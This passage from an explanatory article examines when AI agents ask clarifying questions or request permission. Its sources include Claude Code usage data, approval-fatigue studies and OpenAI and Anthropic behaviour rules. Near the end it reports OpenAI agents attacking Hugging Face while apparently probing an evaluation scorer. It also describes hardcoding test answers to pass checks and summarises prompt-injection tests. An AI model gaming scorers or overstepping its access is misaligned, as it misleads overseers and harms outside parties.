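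In the third row, the archive eventually empties itself, so a user who overlooks the mistake still loses the files. Archiving is then better than asking only if the user notices at least 97% of mistakes. REVOIR sets the chance of a correction equal to the chance that the assistant's leading guess is wrong, which is right only if users notice every error. The six answers that satisfied the human readers but not the simulated user suggest that people miss some errors.

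A backup can make an otherwise permanent deletion correctable. If making a backup reduces the value by 0.05 and the user notices every mistake, deleting with a backup is worth 0.92, slightly more than asking. In its published rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI recommends both backups and dry runs, which show what a command would do without carrying it out.

The value of a question also changes during a long task. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats asking mid-task as a value-of-information problem and cites earlier research finding that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do their work. An assistant that has already spent an hour editing the wrong folder can't recover that hour by asking which one the user meant.

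### How often deployed agents ask

In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a study of the use of Claude Code, its agent that writes and runs software on a user's computer. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* reports that it paused more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on simple ones. It offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of its pauses, gathered diagnostic information in 21%, and asked about a vague request in 13%. These figures do not measure how often it failed to ask when it should have.

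The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and that this share grew with experience. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they were still paying attention. They may have moved from checking every action to watching for unusual ones.

### Permission requests that people stop reading

An agent can ask a clarifying question to learn what the user wants, or request permission to run a particular command. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who get many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

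Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans. They may read plans more carefully, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a routine command does.

A controlled study provides better evidence. An outside research company paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task, told them they were under evaluation but not for what, and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, with a rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were working in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than with their own files. Anthropic also published the results to support its switch from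 asking the user to approve each action to using an automated check, which has been the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans since August 14, 2026.

If users catch wrong deletions at the testers' rate of 13.6%, a permission request does little to protect the drafts. Suppose the assistant asks "Delete this folder?" before deleting it permanently, and asking reduces the value of the outcome by 0.1. The average value is then −0.85, compared with −1.03 for deleting without asking and 0 for leaving both folders alone. Asking "Which folder do you mean?" is worth 0.9 because the user has to think of an answer and cannot approve the assistant's guess without reading it.

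Each request also makes the next one less useful, because the user gives it less attention. REVOIR penalizes long messages but does not account for this effect. An agent that asks permission for 50 harmless commands may prevent no harm by asking, and then get a careless approval for the 51st. The effect is hard to include in a calculation about a single question, because the harm may come much later and in an unrelated task.

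Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the same study. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that the check is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still misses 11%. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety monitoring flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so some of this difference may come from the kinds of work they were doing.

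An automated check can compare a command with what the user has said, but it cannot supply a preference the user has never stated. If there are two drafts folders, deleting either one might seem to fit the user's request equally well. The check can lead to fewer permission requests, but the agent still has to recognize when to ask what the user means.

### What developers' rules say about asking

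OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. It tells them to avoid asking trivial questions and to assume a user has the preferences of an average, reasonable person. If a request is unclear, the model should give an answer that works for several interpretations or make a safe guess, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. When it can act on the world, it should keep the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding low. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* likewise says agents should fill in missing details themselves while controlling their side effects.

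For long tasks, OpenAI wants the user and the model to agree at the start on a scope, which covers what the model may do, how much time, money and data it may use, and when it has to stop and ask. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the model proposes dates, a hotel area and a $4,000 budget before it books anything. The household robot similarly asked permission to change certain features, but it chose its questions by minimax regret, while OpenAI gives no formula. OpenAI also warns against a scope so narrow that the user gets into the habit of approving everything.

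In another example, a user asks the model to unsubscribe them from newsletters they don't read and delete old promotional emails. The recommended response is to show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing, and to archive the emails instead of deleting them, so that the action can be reversed. By the figures in the table above, archiving is a good choice if the user would notice a missing email. Showing the list also lets a single question cover many actions.

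Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write that they generally prefer cultivating good values and judgment to imposing strict rules, and that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'". Asking about everything is therefore not automatically the cautious choice. Firm rules can still be better where a mistake would be severe, because people can predict whether a model will follow them and check whether it did.

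These documents describe how models are meant to behave. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, so the rules are not evidence of how often its models ask before taking an irreversible action.

### Looking for the answer instead of asking

A software agent can often find out what it needs without disturbing anyone. In the drafts example, it could check when the user last opened each folder. According to Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, Claude Code's default before the automated check was that it could read anything in the folder where it started but needed approval to change code or systems. This let it investigate without adding to approval fatigue.

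Many investigations do change something. An agent might restart a server to find out whether it is causing an error, and interrupt everyone using it. Running a program's tests may overwrite records if the tests use a live database. Sending a test email to check whether an address works leaves a message in somebody's inbox. These are probes, and like the economists' pilot project, they may do some of the damage the agent is trying to avoid. The agent can test more safely on a copy of the system, provided the copy is separate from the original and similar enough for the results to apply.

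Reading files can do harm too. A folder of drafts might contain medical letters or other people's confidential messages, and a cloud-based assistant sends what it reads to the company that runs the model. The user may have given permission to tidy the folder without thinking about what the assistant would read and send. Checking file names and dates first would reveal less and might be enough to identify the right folder.

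A request to read a web page can give information away. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user gives the model their income and social security number and asks whether they qualify for a tax credit. A website offers an instant check if the model puts both numbers in the web address. Opening that address retrieves a page, but it also sends the numbers to whoever runs the site. OpenAI therefore counts requests that contain sensitive data as side effects.

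The material an agent reads may also contain hidden instructions meant to take control of it, an attack known as prompt injection. Read-only access prevents an agent from changing files directly, but it does not protect the agent from instructions hidden in them. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 such attacks ten times each. None of the attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the automated check on, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar check. Successful attacks could have led to fraud or the theft of private data.

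### Learning the scorer and learning what people want

An agent may also investigate to get a better score. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The evaluation organization METR judged in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer in their evaluation worked.

Learning how a scorer works is different from learning what people want. Suppose a user asks a coding agent for a program that calculates sales tax, and three automatic tests check the result. Reading the tests gives the agent evidence of what the program should do, but it also shows that a program containing only the three expected answers would pass. A permission rule based on reading and writing therefore can't allow one kind of learning and prevent the other.

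The value-of-information formula does not distinguish them either, because it works with any score. If $U$ is the test result, learning the three expected answers is very valuable. If $U$ is what the user wants, those answers are valuable only for what they reveal about how to calculate the tax on other sales. An agent in an assistance game has a reason to ask the user about a case the tests don't cover, while an agent that cares only about passing does not, and would do worse by asking if the user responded by adding a fourth test.
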